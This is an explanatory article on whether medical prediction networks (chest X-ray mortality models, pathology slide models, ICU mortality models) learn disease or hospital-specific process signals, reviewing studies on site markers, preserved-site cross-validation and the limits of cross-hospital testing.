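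The findings also depended on how each trial recorded them. Radiologists noted an enlarged heart or other cardiovascular abnormality in 3.7% of the PLCO test group and only 1.1% of the NLST group, although more NLST participants reported past heart trouble. Findings could also affect later care, because the trials sent them to the participants and their doctors. If a nodule led to treatment that saved someone, it would look less dangerous than it was, as asthma did in the Pittsburgh data. This effect was probably small, since X-ray screening did not reduce deaths from lung cancer in PLCO.

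Adding the film to known risk factors improved prediction modestly. In PLCO, the ten risk factors alone had an AUC of 0.76, about the same as the film alone, and adding the film raised it to 0.78. In NLST, where smoking history separated people less, adding the film raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.72. Lu and colleagues compare this to the gain from measuring calcium in the heart's arteries, which raised the AUC for major heart events from 0.79 to 0.83 in another study.

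Two years later, a team that included Lu tested whether radiologists could predict death from chest films. *Radiologists can visually predict mortality risk* (Weiss, Taron et al., 2021) used three sets of 100 NLST films, and half of the people in each set had died during the six-year follow-up. Two radiologists read the films together and agreed on each rating. For the first set, they listed every abnormality and also judged from the film as a whole whether the person looked likely to die, an impression the paper calls *gestalt*. Neither the diagnostic findings nor the total number of abnormalities predicted death, but gestalt predicted it weakly (AUC 0.60).

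On the second set, the radiologists rated each film on a five-point scale, then learned who had died and looked at the films again. On the third set, which served as the test, they knew nothing about the participants:

| | Radiologists | CXR-Risk |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (95% interval) | 0.68 (0.58–0.78) | 0.67 (0.57–0.77) |
| People who died, rated moderate risk or higher | 39 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Survivors, rated moderate risk or higher | 26 of 50 | 27 of 50 |

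Two radiologists who practiced on 200 films matched a network trained on more than 80,000, but the intervals are wide enough that the true difference could be several points in either direction. The radiologists may have had an advantage because their practice films came from NLST, like the test films, while the network was trained on films from PLCO.

Weiss and colleagues report that the radiologists and the network put 82% of the films in the same risk group or in neighbouring ones. That is a loose standard, because most ratings fell in the middle three groups. By a stricter standard, calculated from the paper's counts with moderate or higher treated as high risk, the two agreed on 62 of the 100 people. Two readers who each picked 65 people at random would agree on about 55. The radiologists and the network both flagged 46 people, and each flagged 19 whom the other did not, so they were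 about equally accurate but did not always make the same mistakes. Adding the two high-or-low judgements together gives an AUC of about 0.67, against 0.63 for the radiologists' judgement alone and 0.61 for the network's. With 100 films this improvement could be chance, but if it holds up, the network could help a radiologist even if it is no more accurate than one.

### Same image, same context, same question

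A fair comparison requires the radiologists to look at the same films as the network, because a checklist filled in for another purpose leaves out most of what they saw. Weiss and colleagues used the original image files, so the radiologists probably had more detail than the network. Lu and colleagues say the network might improve with higher resolution.

The radiologist and the network also need the same context. In the 2021 test, neither had the person's age or history. A radiologist in a clinic would know both, so a network that uses only the image should be compared with a radiologist who has those facts, or be given them too. If a test includes portable films, the radiologist should be allowed to consider that a patient could not stand, since the network can use that information.

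A fair comparison between radiologists and a neural network also requires that both answer the same question and have the same chance to learn from outcomes. Lu and colleagues point out that doctors rarely find out what happened to their patients ten years after an X-ray. The network trained on thousands of known deaths, so radiologists without that feedback are at a disadvantage that has little to do with how well they see the image. The rating scale also matters, because a yes-or-no answer discards most of a radiologist's judgment about how high the risk is. The radiologists' AUC was 0.60 with two grades and 0.69 with five, but they had had more practice by the time they used five grades, and the difference was not statistically significant.

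One joint reading by two people can't show how well radiologists in general would do. *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays* compared a network with 15 radiologists, though the task was to detect a diagnosis, severe thickening or enlargement of the heart's main pumping chamber. The labels came from heart ultrasound scans. The network did better than each radiologist individually. At the same specificity of 73%, it detected 71% of cases, compared with 66% for the radiologists' combined vote.

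### From volunteers to patients

Lu and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to people with symptoms or to other kinds of film. No published study since then seems to have tested CXR-Risk in routine hospital patients, so the evidence for them comes from related models.

The model most similar to CXR-Risk is CXR CVD-Risk, which was also developed on cancer-screening films but predicts major cardiovascular events within ten years, not death from any cause. According to Medical Xpress (2024), among 8,869 outpatients whose standard heart-risk score was unknown, those with a predicted risk of 7.5% or more had 1.73 times the adjusted rate of events. *Deep Learning to Estimate Cardiovascular Risk From Chest Radiographs* (2024) reports an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.88 (interval 1.24 to 2.85) among 2,132 outpatients with a known score. These ratios should be smaller than CXR-Risk's 4.8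 because they compare two broad groups, while the 4.8 compares the highest- and lowest-risk groups. Unlike in the screening trials, the care process could affect these results, because a doctor ordered each film for some reason and the outcomes came from medical records, which are fuller for people who visit more often.

*Deep learning to predict long-term mortality from plain chest X-ray* describes a separate network for patients referred for an examination of the heart's arteries at a hospital in Brescia, Italy. The researchers excluded anyone with a previous stent, heart surgery or an implanted device, so the network could not use signs of earlier heart operations to predict death. On 1,170 test patients, the network had an AUC of 0.793, compared with 0.735 for age alone.

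The date of the film is a bigger worry here than in PLCO. The label was whether the patient was alive or dead in August 2022, regardless of when the film was taken, and follow-up ranged from about three to nine years for the middle half of patients. The hospital had used nine X-ray machines, and a network that could distinguish older machines from newer ones would have a clue to how long each patient had been followed. The highest-scoring group was also the youngest, averaging 64 years old against 69 in the lowest-scoring group, which is odd because older patients in the same study were more likely to die. Survival curves, which allow for the length of follow-up, still separated the groups, so the date can't be the whole explanation. In 193 patients from Leiden the AUC was 0.71, but the interval ran from 0.49 to 0.92, which includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

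CXR-Age, from the same research group as CXR-Risk, has had the most outside testing. Its developers first trained it to estimate people's actual age from a chest X-ray, then adjusted it on PLCO data so that the estimated age reflects the risk of death. *Deep Learning to Estimate Biological Age From Chest Radiographs* (2021) reported that in PLCO, five extra years of CXR-Age were associated with 2.26 times the death rate, compared with 1.77 times for five extra years of actual age. These ratios may not be directly comparable, because if CXR-Age varies less between people than actual age does, a five-year gap in CXR-Age is a larger difference. The improvement when the researchers added CXR-Age to a model that already included age, risk factors and X-ray findings is better evidence of its value.

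Most of the later tests again used people who were not ill. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *CXR-Age external testing cohort (Seoul National University Hospital Gangnam Center, 2004–2018)*, describe 36,924 people without symptoms who came for health check-ups in Seoul. Later researchers cite that study as confirming the American results. Another Korean team used a different network, AgeNet, on 421,894 healthy people and linked faster ageing on chest films to death, according to AuntMinnie's *AI aging estimates based on chest x-rays linked to mortality*. *Deep learning chest X-ray age, epigenetic aging clocks* (2025) compares CXR-Age with two measures of ageing based on DNA. CXR-Age also correlates with coronary calcium and frailty, which is good evidence that it reflects the body, since ward routines do not cause calcium to build up in the arteries.

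Li, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Detection on Chest Radiography*, trained a network to detect lung nodules on films from Tianjin, China, then applied it without retraining to 24,697 PLCO participants. They report AUCs for death of 0.925 at one year and 0.810 at 12 years. The model also uses age, sex, smoking and family history, so these figures don't show what the film contributes. The one-year sensitivity (0.748), specificity (0.992) and accuracy (0.999) can't all be right as printed, because accuracy is a weighted average of the other two and can't exceed both.

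The hospital test of CXR-Age is recent. Stambollxhiu, Kumpf and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-derived biological age from preoperative chest radiographs predicts mortality*, applied it to 1,269 patients in Munich before procedures for structural heart disease, mainly faulty valves. They analysed the 518 patients who had a new aortic valve inserted through a catheter separately from the other 751, most of whom had open surgery. These are the AUCs for death within 30 days:

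| | Catheter valve (7 deaths) | Other procedures (12 deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| CXR-Age | 0.952 | 0.874 |
| Actual age | 0.880 | 0.786 |
| EuroSCORE II (European surgical risk score) | 0.745 | 0.785 |
| STS-PROM (American surgical risk score) | 0.729 | 0.949 |

CXR-Age did better than the European score in both groups, but it was not significantly better than the patient's actual age in either. The paper concludes that CXR-Age "matches" the American score in surgical patients, but the American score did significantly better in the paper's own test (P = 0.006). The two groups had 7 and 12 deaths, so one or two patients could change the ranking.

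Stambollxhiu and colleagues used only films taken with the beam from the back and excluded patients who had no such film. This removes most of the difference between portable and standing films, but it also excludes patients too ill to stand, so the result doesn't cover some of those at highest risk. The researchers recorded a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator in 81 patients, signs of earlier chest surgery in 15 and a catheter in 25, but did not test whether these affected the score. Only 19 patients died, so a few deaths among those with catheters could account for part of the AUC. Repeating the analysis without the patients who had visible devices would test this.

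## Comparing hospitals: what agreement between sites can show

The usual advice for a model suspected of relying on process signals is to test it at other hospitals. This is useful for finding out whether the model works elsewhere, since a model that fails at another hospital is useless there whatever it learned. The test is much less reliable for showing that a model has learned about disease. People use it that way because scanners, ward routines and ordering habits vary from place to place while disease is much the same everywhere, so they conclude that a model that stays accurate must have learned about disease.

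### Tissue slides that give away the hospital

Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin slices of tumour stained with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. Laboratories mix the dyes differently, stain slides for different lengths of time and use different scanners, so slides look different from one hospital to the next. These differences are *site markers*, features that reveal which hospital, scanner or laboratory produced the data.

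The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public collection of more than 20,000 digital slides from many hospitals. Researchers have used it to train networks that predict survival, mutations and much else. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained a network to identify which hospital had submitted each slide, for six types of cancer. The average AUC for telling one hospital from the rest was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so differences between the hospitals' patients explain little of this result. Standard colour correction methods lowered the AUC, but it stayed above 0.85 for every cancer.

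*Biased data, biased AI*, a study of 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions, found the same with two other networks. One was trained on pictures of everyday objects, and its internal description of a slide was enough to identify the institution 70% of the time. The other was trained to distinguish types of cancer on TCGA slides, and its descriptions identified the institution more than 86% of the time. It was not trained to recognise institutions, but may have learned to because they sent in different cancers, although training on any tissue slides would probably have helped too.

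As with the pooled chest films, the hospital is a useful clue because some hospitals have far more positive cases than others. Of the hospitals that sent in at least 20 breast cancer slides, only two had a majority of patients whose cancer had progressed within three years.

### Keeping each hospital in one fold

Developers often test a model on the same collection they trained it on, using *cross-validation*. They divide the patients into, say, three groups called folds, train on two, test on the third, and repeat until each fold has been the test set. If they ignore hospitals when they divide the patients, most hospitals will have patients in all three folds. A network can then learn to associate a certain slide tint with poor outcomes, and score better on the test fold by using the same tint.

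Howard and colleagues propose *preserved-site cross-validation*, which puts all of a hospital's patients in the same fold. The network never sees a training slide from a hospital it is tested on. The difficulty is that whole hospitals are lumpy, and a careless split could put most of the patients who did badly in one fold. Howard and colleagues therefore let an optimisation program choose the split that makes this quantity as small as possible:

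error = sum over folds and outcomes of (patients with that outcome in the fold − one third of all patients with that outcome)²

Suppose six hospitals have 20 patients each, and the cancer progressed in 10, 8, 6, 6, 4 and 2 of them. That makes 36 patients with progression, so each of the three folds should have 12. Pairing the hospitals as 10 + 2, 8 + 4 and 6 + 6 puts exactly 12 in each fold, for an error of zero. Pairing them in the order listed puts 18, 12 and 6 in the folds, for an error of 144.

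The team compared the two kinds of cross-validation on 58 labels. Only some of them were outcomes, and most were facts about the tumour or the patient. These are some of the AUCs:

| Label | Hospitals spread over all folds | Each hospital in one fold |
|---|---|---|
| Three years without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Three years without progression, head and neck cancer | 0.614 | 0.548 |
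| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA gene mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Mucus-producing tumour, bowel cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

The AUC fell by 0.069 on average. Networks could predict 56 of the labels in the ordinary way, but for 20 of those they did no better than guessing once the hospitals were kept apart. Predictions held up best for labels with a known visible basis, such as tumour grade and the hormone receptors of breast cancers. The two outcome predictions in the table were weak to begin with, and in squamous lung cancer the hospital seems to account for all of the apparent skill.

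The University of Chicago was the only hospital in the breast cancer set where most patients had African ancestry (17 of 20). Networks from the ordinary cross-validation were more likely than networks trained without Chicago slides to label tissue from its three European-ancestry patients as African. Three patients is a very small group, but the difference is in the direction expected if the networks had learned the hospital's staining.

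Preserved-site cross-validation hides a real link between tissue and outcome if the link exists in only one hospital's patients. It also needs enough hospitals to balance the folds, and it left a serious imbalance for 7 of the 58 labels, all in bowel cancer. Howard and colleagues still regard a test on an outside dataset as the gold standard, but they warn that a model can pass that test and keep the biases it learned from hospitals' staining.

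### Pathology models since 2025

The 2021 networks are old, and many developers now start from a pathology foundation model, a large network pre-trained on huge numbers of tissue images. Developers hoped this broad training would make hospital differences unimportant. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that ten such models varied widely in their robustness to these differences. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, found weaknesses in all 20 models they tested. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, the team has released its benchmark publicly and hopes that such tests will become routine before a model informs patient care.

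In *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues tested whether the hospital information affects the final prediction for a whole slide. They built training sets of a fixed size from two hospitals at a time, strengthening the link between diagnosis and hospital in five steps from none to complete. The test slides had no such link. As the link in training grew stronger, accuracy on the test slides fell for most of the six models. Two models that had learned from images and text together lost little accuracy on breast cancer.

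The researchers also tried ComBat, a statistical correction that removes each hospital's typical shift and spread from the numbers describing an image. It worsened their combined score for accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 combinations of model, method and dataset, and improved it in 14. Such a correction can't always separate the effects of a hospital's staining from real differences in its patients.

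These tests concern diagnoses. *HERO* (2026), which introduces another pathology model, notes that the field still lacks whole-slide tests of robustness across hospitals on real prognostic tasks. So it isn't clear how much the newest models' survival predictions depend on the hospital, and Howard and colleagues' figures are still a reason to check.

Many developers don't check whether their test data overlap with their training data. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) traced the slides used to train and test models that answer questions about tissue images. On benchmarks built from TCGA, 92.3% to 100% of the test cases were also in the training data, as were nearly all the hospitals.

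A model can also pass a test on separate hospitals by detecting a related biological feature instead of the one it is meant to predict. Howard and colleagues kept the hospitals separate and found that networks could still predict two features of bowel cancer, mutations in the BRAF gene and microsatellite instability (MSI), a fault in DNA repair. But BRAF mutations often occur together with MSI. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, by Dawood, Branson and colleagues, reports that accuracy for one marker varies a lot with the status of the others. A 2026 University of Warwick press release about the study, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, explains that a network may be detecting signs of MSI and using them to predict BRAF mutations. Accuracy for BRAF fell substantially when the researchers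 looked only at tumours with MSI.

MSI is a property of the tumour, so this shortcut doesn't depend on how patients are cared for. It works at other hospitals because the two abnormalities are associated in patients everywhere. A process signal can also work at other hospitals if it means the same thing everywhere, as a portable X-ray does.

### Trends in the patient and habits of measurement

Intensive care records allow a direct test of this, because the measurements and the pattern of measuring can go into separate models. In the preprint *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) predicted death in hospital for patients who were still in intensive care after 48 hours. He trained the models on 7,762 patients from one Boston hospital (MIMIC-III), then tested them on 21,682 later patients from the same hospital (MIMIC-IV) and 43,878 patients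 from 204 hospitals in the shared eICU database.

Three of his models matter most here. The snapshot model uses mainly the latest value of each measurement. The trend model adds summaries of how severe the values were and how they rose, fell and varied over the 48 hours. The pattern model adds how often and when staff took the measurements.

Pike's main measure is *log loss*, the average over patients of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. If a patient dies, a model that predicted an 80% risk of death scores 0.22 for that patient, and one that predicted 20% scores 1.61. A model that gave every patient in eICU the average risk of 12.3% would score 0.373.

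| Model | Log loss, same hospital | AUC, same hospital | Log loss, eICU | AUC, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 0.298 | 0.849 | 0.309 | 0.790 |
| Snapshot and trends | 0.284 | 0.870 | 0.294 | 0.819 |
| Snapshot, trends and patterns | 0.279 | 0.876 | 0.295 | 0.818 |

Adding the trends lowered the log loss by 0.0136 at the Boston hospital and by 0.0145 in eICU, and it helped at 91% of the 79 larger eICU hospitals. Adding the measurement patterns lowered it by a further 0.0056 in Boston but had no clear effect in eICU, where the log loss rose by 0.0011 (interval −0.0009 to +0.0036). When the eICU hospitals are weighted equally, the pattern model was significantly worse than the trend model, by 0.0034.

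That result fits the usual expectation that physiological signals transfer between hospitals and process signals don't, but the measurement patterns did transfer when Pike ran the experiment in the other direction. When he trained on eICU patients, the patterns helped at eICU hospitals that the model had never seen (0.0040) and in both Boston groups (0.0054 and 0.0038). They still helped in the Boston groups when he cut the eICU training set to 7,762 patients. This process signal therefore passed the cross-site test that is supposed to screen such signals out.

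Pike suggests that a model trained at many hospitals learns what measurement patterns mean in general, rather than at one hospital. Adding more Boston patients to the training data did not clearly improve results in eICU, which fits his suggestion. He notes that the databases also differ in their patients and definitions, so he can't isolate the effect of having many hospitals.

The trend model, too, reflects staff decisions as well as physiology, because a trend needs at least two measurements and someone decided to take the second. Pike compared whole sets of inputs (41, 325 and 500 variables), so some of what he attributes to trends may reflect how closely staff were watching patients.

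### What happened when the timing changed

Pike then varied the timing of the measurements but not their number. He kept about a quarter of each patient's measurements, either chosen at random from the whole 48 hours or taken mainly from the most recent hours. He recalculated the inputs and ran the Boston models on the thinned eICU records without retraining them.

Spreading the measurements out gave a lower log loss than keeping a random quarter, by 0.043 for the pattern model and 0.007 for the trend model. In another test he compared deleting the last 12 hours of measurements with deleting the same number at random. Losing the last 12 hours raised the log loss by 0.032 for the pattern model and 0.007 for the trend model. The pattern model's extra loss is several times larger than the 0.0056 gain from the patterns in Boston.

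Choosing different measurements also changes what the record shows about the body, as Pike acknowledges, and real wards don't drop measurements at random. The comparison with the trend model reduces the first problem but doesn't remove it.

Among models trained within eICU, the pattern model lost its advantage over the trend model when Pike kept half of the measurements, and did worse than it when he kept a quarter. After he retrained both models on records thinned to the same degree, the pattern model was ahead again, by about 0.004 in both cases. But the retrained pattern models did worse on complete records, so a hospital would need to know how measurements will be taken where the model is used. In a formula combining the two models' predictions, the pattern model's coefficient fell from 0.50 on complete records to 0.09 on records with a quarter of the measurements.

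### A diagram of where the record comes from

Shahin and colleagues proved that one dataset can't separate a test's result from the decision to order it. They then ask whether comparing hospitals can. Their preprint consists of proofs and uses no patient data. They disclose using a language model to check proofs and to draft revisions of some of them. The central example is simple enough to check by hand.

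They start from a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another:

- **Hospital → true state of the body.** Case mix differs between hospitals.
- **Hospital → decision to test.** Each hospital has its own ordering habits.
- **True state → decision to test.** Doctors order a test when they suspect something.
- **Decision to test → recorded value.** A value exists only if somebody did the test. If the patient dies or goes home first, there is none.
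- **Record → model's summary.** The model boils the record down to a score, a flag or a list of numbers.
- **True state → outcome.**

The diagram has no arrow from the hospital to the outcome. An arrow would mean that two patients in exactly the same state have different chances of dying at different hospitals, for example because one hospital gives better treatment. Shahin and colleagues call the hypothesis that there is no such difference *biological invariance*. The question is whether data can show that it is true.

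The causal graph also has no arrow from the test to the outcome. This assumption is debatable, since a high lactate result can prompt treatment that saves the patient. Shahin and colleagues say the problem takes a different form when a result changes treatment in this way.

### A lactate test that nobody ordered

Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness. The paper shows four patients, two of whom had the test:

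| Patient | Lactate ordered? | Recorded value (mmol/L) | Value as stored for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| B | Yes | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| C | No | None | −1 |
| D | No | None | −1 |

Patients C and D have lactate in their blood, but no one drew a sample to measure it. Most methods for missing data were built to estimate values that were measured and then lost. Here they would be estimating the result of a test that was never done.

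When unmeasured values are stored as −1, anyone can rebuild the table's second column from its last. A developer who deletes the order column to remove the process signal therefore leaves that signal in the value column.

Other fillers cause the same problem. If every untested patient gets the average value, that exact average marks a patient as untested. Shahin and colleagues show that a filled-in column carries no information about whether a test was ordered only if the fillers have the same distribution as the tested patients' values. Some untested patients would then get a lactate of 4.2, although their doctors saw no reason to test them.

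### How a comparison can refute a hypothesis

The cross-hospital test groups patients who have the same model summary and compares their death rates between hospitals. If two things determine the death rate in such a group, namely how ill the patients really are and how likely each state is to kill them, we can write:

death rate for a given summary at a hospital = sum over true states of (death rate in that state at that hospital) × (share of the group who are in that state)

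The death rate among patients with a given model summary is the same at every hospital if three conditions hold. First, patients in the same true state die at the same rate at every hospital (biological invariance). Second, once we know a patient's true state and hospital, the clinical order and the model's summary add no information about whether the patient will die. Third, patients with a given summary have the same mix of true states at every hospital.

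The second condition needs care when the outcome is death. A patient who dies before the blood draw has no result, so a missing result would predict death for a reason unrelated to the doctor's suspicions. Shahin and colleagues therefore count deaths only from the end of the period in which staff take the measurements. Pike's design similarly starts at 48 hours.

If the death rates differ between hospitals by more than chance would explain, at least one of the three conditions is false, but the comparison doesn't show which.

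### The 9.6-point gap, worked by hand

Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients and use the same model to flag patients as high-risk for sepsis. At both hospitals, the model flags 90% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it, and 80% of patients with sepsis die within 30 days, compared with 20% of the others. (These death rates are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.) The only difference is that 30% of patients at Hospital A have sepsis, compared with 70% at Hospital B.

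| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 300 | 700 |
| Flagged, with sepsis | 270 | 630 |
| Flagged, without sepsis | 70 | 30 |
| All flagged | 340 | 660 |
| Deaths among flagged | 216 + 14 = 230 | 504 + 6 = 510 |
| Death rate among flagged | 67.6% | 77.3% |
| Deaths among unflagged | 150 of 660 | 110 of 340 |
| Death rate among unflagged | 22.7% | 32.4% |

Flagged patients are 9.6 percentage points more likely to die at Hospital B than at Hospital A, and the gap is the same for unflagged patients. Sepsis is equally deadly at both hospitals. The gap arises because the flag is imperfect. At Hospital A, 270 of the 340 flagged patients (79%) have sepsis, compared with 630 of 660 (95%) at Hospital B. The third condition fails even though biological invariance holds.

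Now suppose the flag is never wrong, so 340 patients at A and 660 at B have sepsis. Of the patients with sepsis, 67.6% die at A and 77.3% die at B, perhaps because B gives antibiotics later. Patients without sepsis also do worse at B. The records would contain the same numbers of flagged patients and deaths as before, but biological invariance is now false and the third condition holds.

In the first story, moving a patient with sepsis from A to B does not change the patient's risk of dying, while in the second it adds 9.6 points. A study with about 340 flagged patients per hospital would usually detect the gap, but even a million per hospital would not show which story is true.

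Shahin and colleagues prove that an equivalent second explanation exists whenever biological invariance holds and the death rates still differ. For an illness that is either present or absent, this happens exactly when the illness affects the outcome, the case mix differs and the summary is imperfect. Almost any two real hospitals and any real model will meet these conditions. We should therefore expect a difference between hospitals even if the biology is identical, so a failed test is weak evidence that the biology differs. This confusion can do harm when a group of patients has both a different case mix and worse care, because researchers may mistake the effects of the care for a biological difference between populations.

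### Why a passed test doesn't settle it either

Two hospitals can have the same death rate among flagged patients even when patients in the same state have quite different chances at each. Suppose that half of the flagged patients at each hospital need surgery. At Hospital A, 50% die whether or not they need surgery. Hospital B has excellent surgeons and a poor medical ward, so 30% of its surgical patients die and 70% of the others do. Both hospitals have an overall death rate of 50%, so they would pass a test that compares only these rates.

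This depends on the good and bad care cancelling exactly, which Shahin and colleagues accept is untypical, so agreement favours the explanation that the hospitals are alike. Agreement is stronger evidence when it recurs across many pairs of hospitals and many kinds of measurement. But differences that nearly cancel could leave a gap too small to detect in an ordinary sample. Shahin and colleagues recommend describing a passed test as "consistent with" the three conditions taken together, and a failed one as "inconsistent with" them.

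Without the other two conditions, biological invariance can't be refuted. If the "true state" can include anything about a patient, it can include whatever determined that the patient would die. Any difference between hospitals can then be attributed to differences between their patients.

None of this concerns how well a model predicts. The paper describes the pattern of missing tests as often among the most informative inputs, and it doesn't claim that developers should drop this pattern or that models fail at new hospitals. Testing a model at another hospital measures how well it works there, which is what a hospital buying an alarm wants to know. In Pike's eICU models, for example, measurement patterns improved prediction in Boston whether or not they had anything to do with biology.

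### How wrong would the flag have to be?

The researchers suggest calculating how large a gap case mix could produce. Assume that the flag is wrong equally often in patients with and without sepsis, and call that error rate ε. The true share of patients with sepsis is then:

share with sepsis = (share flagged − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

At Hospital A, with 34% flagged and an error rate of 10%, this gives (0.34 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.30, the expected value. Case mix would contribute most if everyone with sepsis died and nobody else did. At an error rate of 10%, 79.4% of flagged patients at Hospital A and 95.5% at the other hospital have sepsis, so case mix could create a gap in death rates of up to 16 points. That maximum falls to 7.5 points at an error rate of 5% and 2.9 points at 2%.

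An error rate below about 6.3% therefore can't explain a gap of 9.6 points. If doctors reviewed a sample of charts and found that the flag was wrong in only 2% of patients, case mix would be an unlikely explanation for the gap. The calculation assumes that sepsis is either present or absent and that the flag has the same error rate in both hospitals.

### When the data can decide

Testing every patient lifts the limit on what a single dataset can show. It also removes one source of confusion when comparing hospitals, because ordering habits no longer affect the record of that test. Many hospitals give nearly every patient a full blood count, and the screening trials came similarly close with X-rays.

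Testing everyone isn't enough. In the worked example, if staff measured lactate in all 2,000 patients, the gap would still be 9.6 points, because the flag would still be wrong 10% of the time and the hospitals would still have different patients. Shahin and colleagues give two sets of further conditions under which the data would be enough.

Death rates can be compared between hospitals using a test that captures everything about the body that matters for the outcome and works the same way at every hospital, provided that every state of the body occurs at every hospital. In the example, this would be a test that always shows who has sepsis. If it found 300 cases at A with 240 deaths and 700 at B with 560, the death rate would be 80% at both. If it found 340 and 660 cases, with death rates of 67.6% and 77.3%, care or something else about the hospitals would differ. Few real tests come close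 to this standard.

The other needs two imperfect tests instead of a perfect one. Staff must do both tests on every patient at two hospitals with different shares of sick patients. Each test must be better than guessing and have the same error rates at both hospitals. Among patients in the same true state at the same hospital, the two tests and the outcome must be independent, so that an error on one test doesn't make an error on the other more likely.

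Suppose that the flag is the first test and that the second is also right 90% of the time. At Hospital A, 250 patients would be positive on both, 180 on one only and 570 on neither. At Hospital B the figures would be 570, 180 and 250. From the full pattern of results at both hospitals, one can work out the share of patients with sepsis at each and the error rates of both tests. The deaths then give two equations for Hospital A, where *x* is the death rate with sepsis and *y* the rate without it:

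270*x* + 70*y* = 230 (deaths among patients positive on the first test)

30*x* + 630*y* = 150 (deaths among patients negative on it)

The only solution is *x* = 0.8 and *y* = 0.2. The same calculation for Hospital B gives the same answer, so sepsis is equally deadly at both hospitals. The difference in case mix that caused the ambiguity also makes the problem solvable.

The data can't confirm that the tests' errors are independent, and often they won't be. For instance, liver disease can raise both lactate and bilirubin, so two tests based on them could be wrong in the same patients. But Shahin and colleagues argue that these are at least assumptions about laboratory tests, which laboratory research can examine, rather than about how hospitals treat people.

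Hospitals could apply the paper's other remedy, which is to vary who gets tested, either at random or through a new guideline that wards adopt at different times. The paper's proofs don't cover what such an experiment could establish, but it would produce lactate results for patients like C and D, whom doctors would otherwise have left untested.
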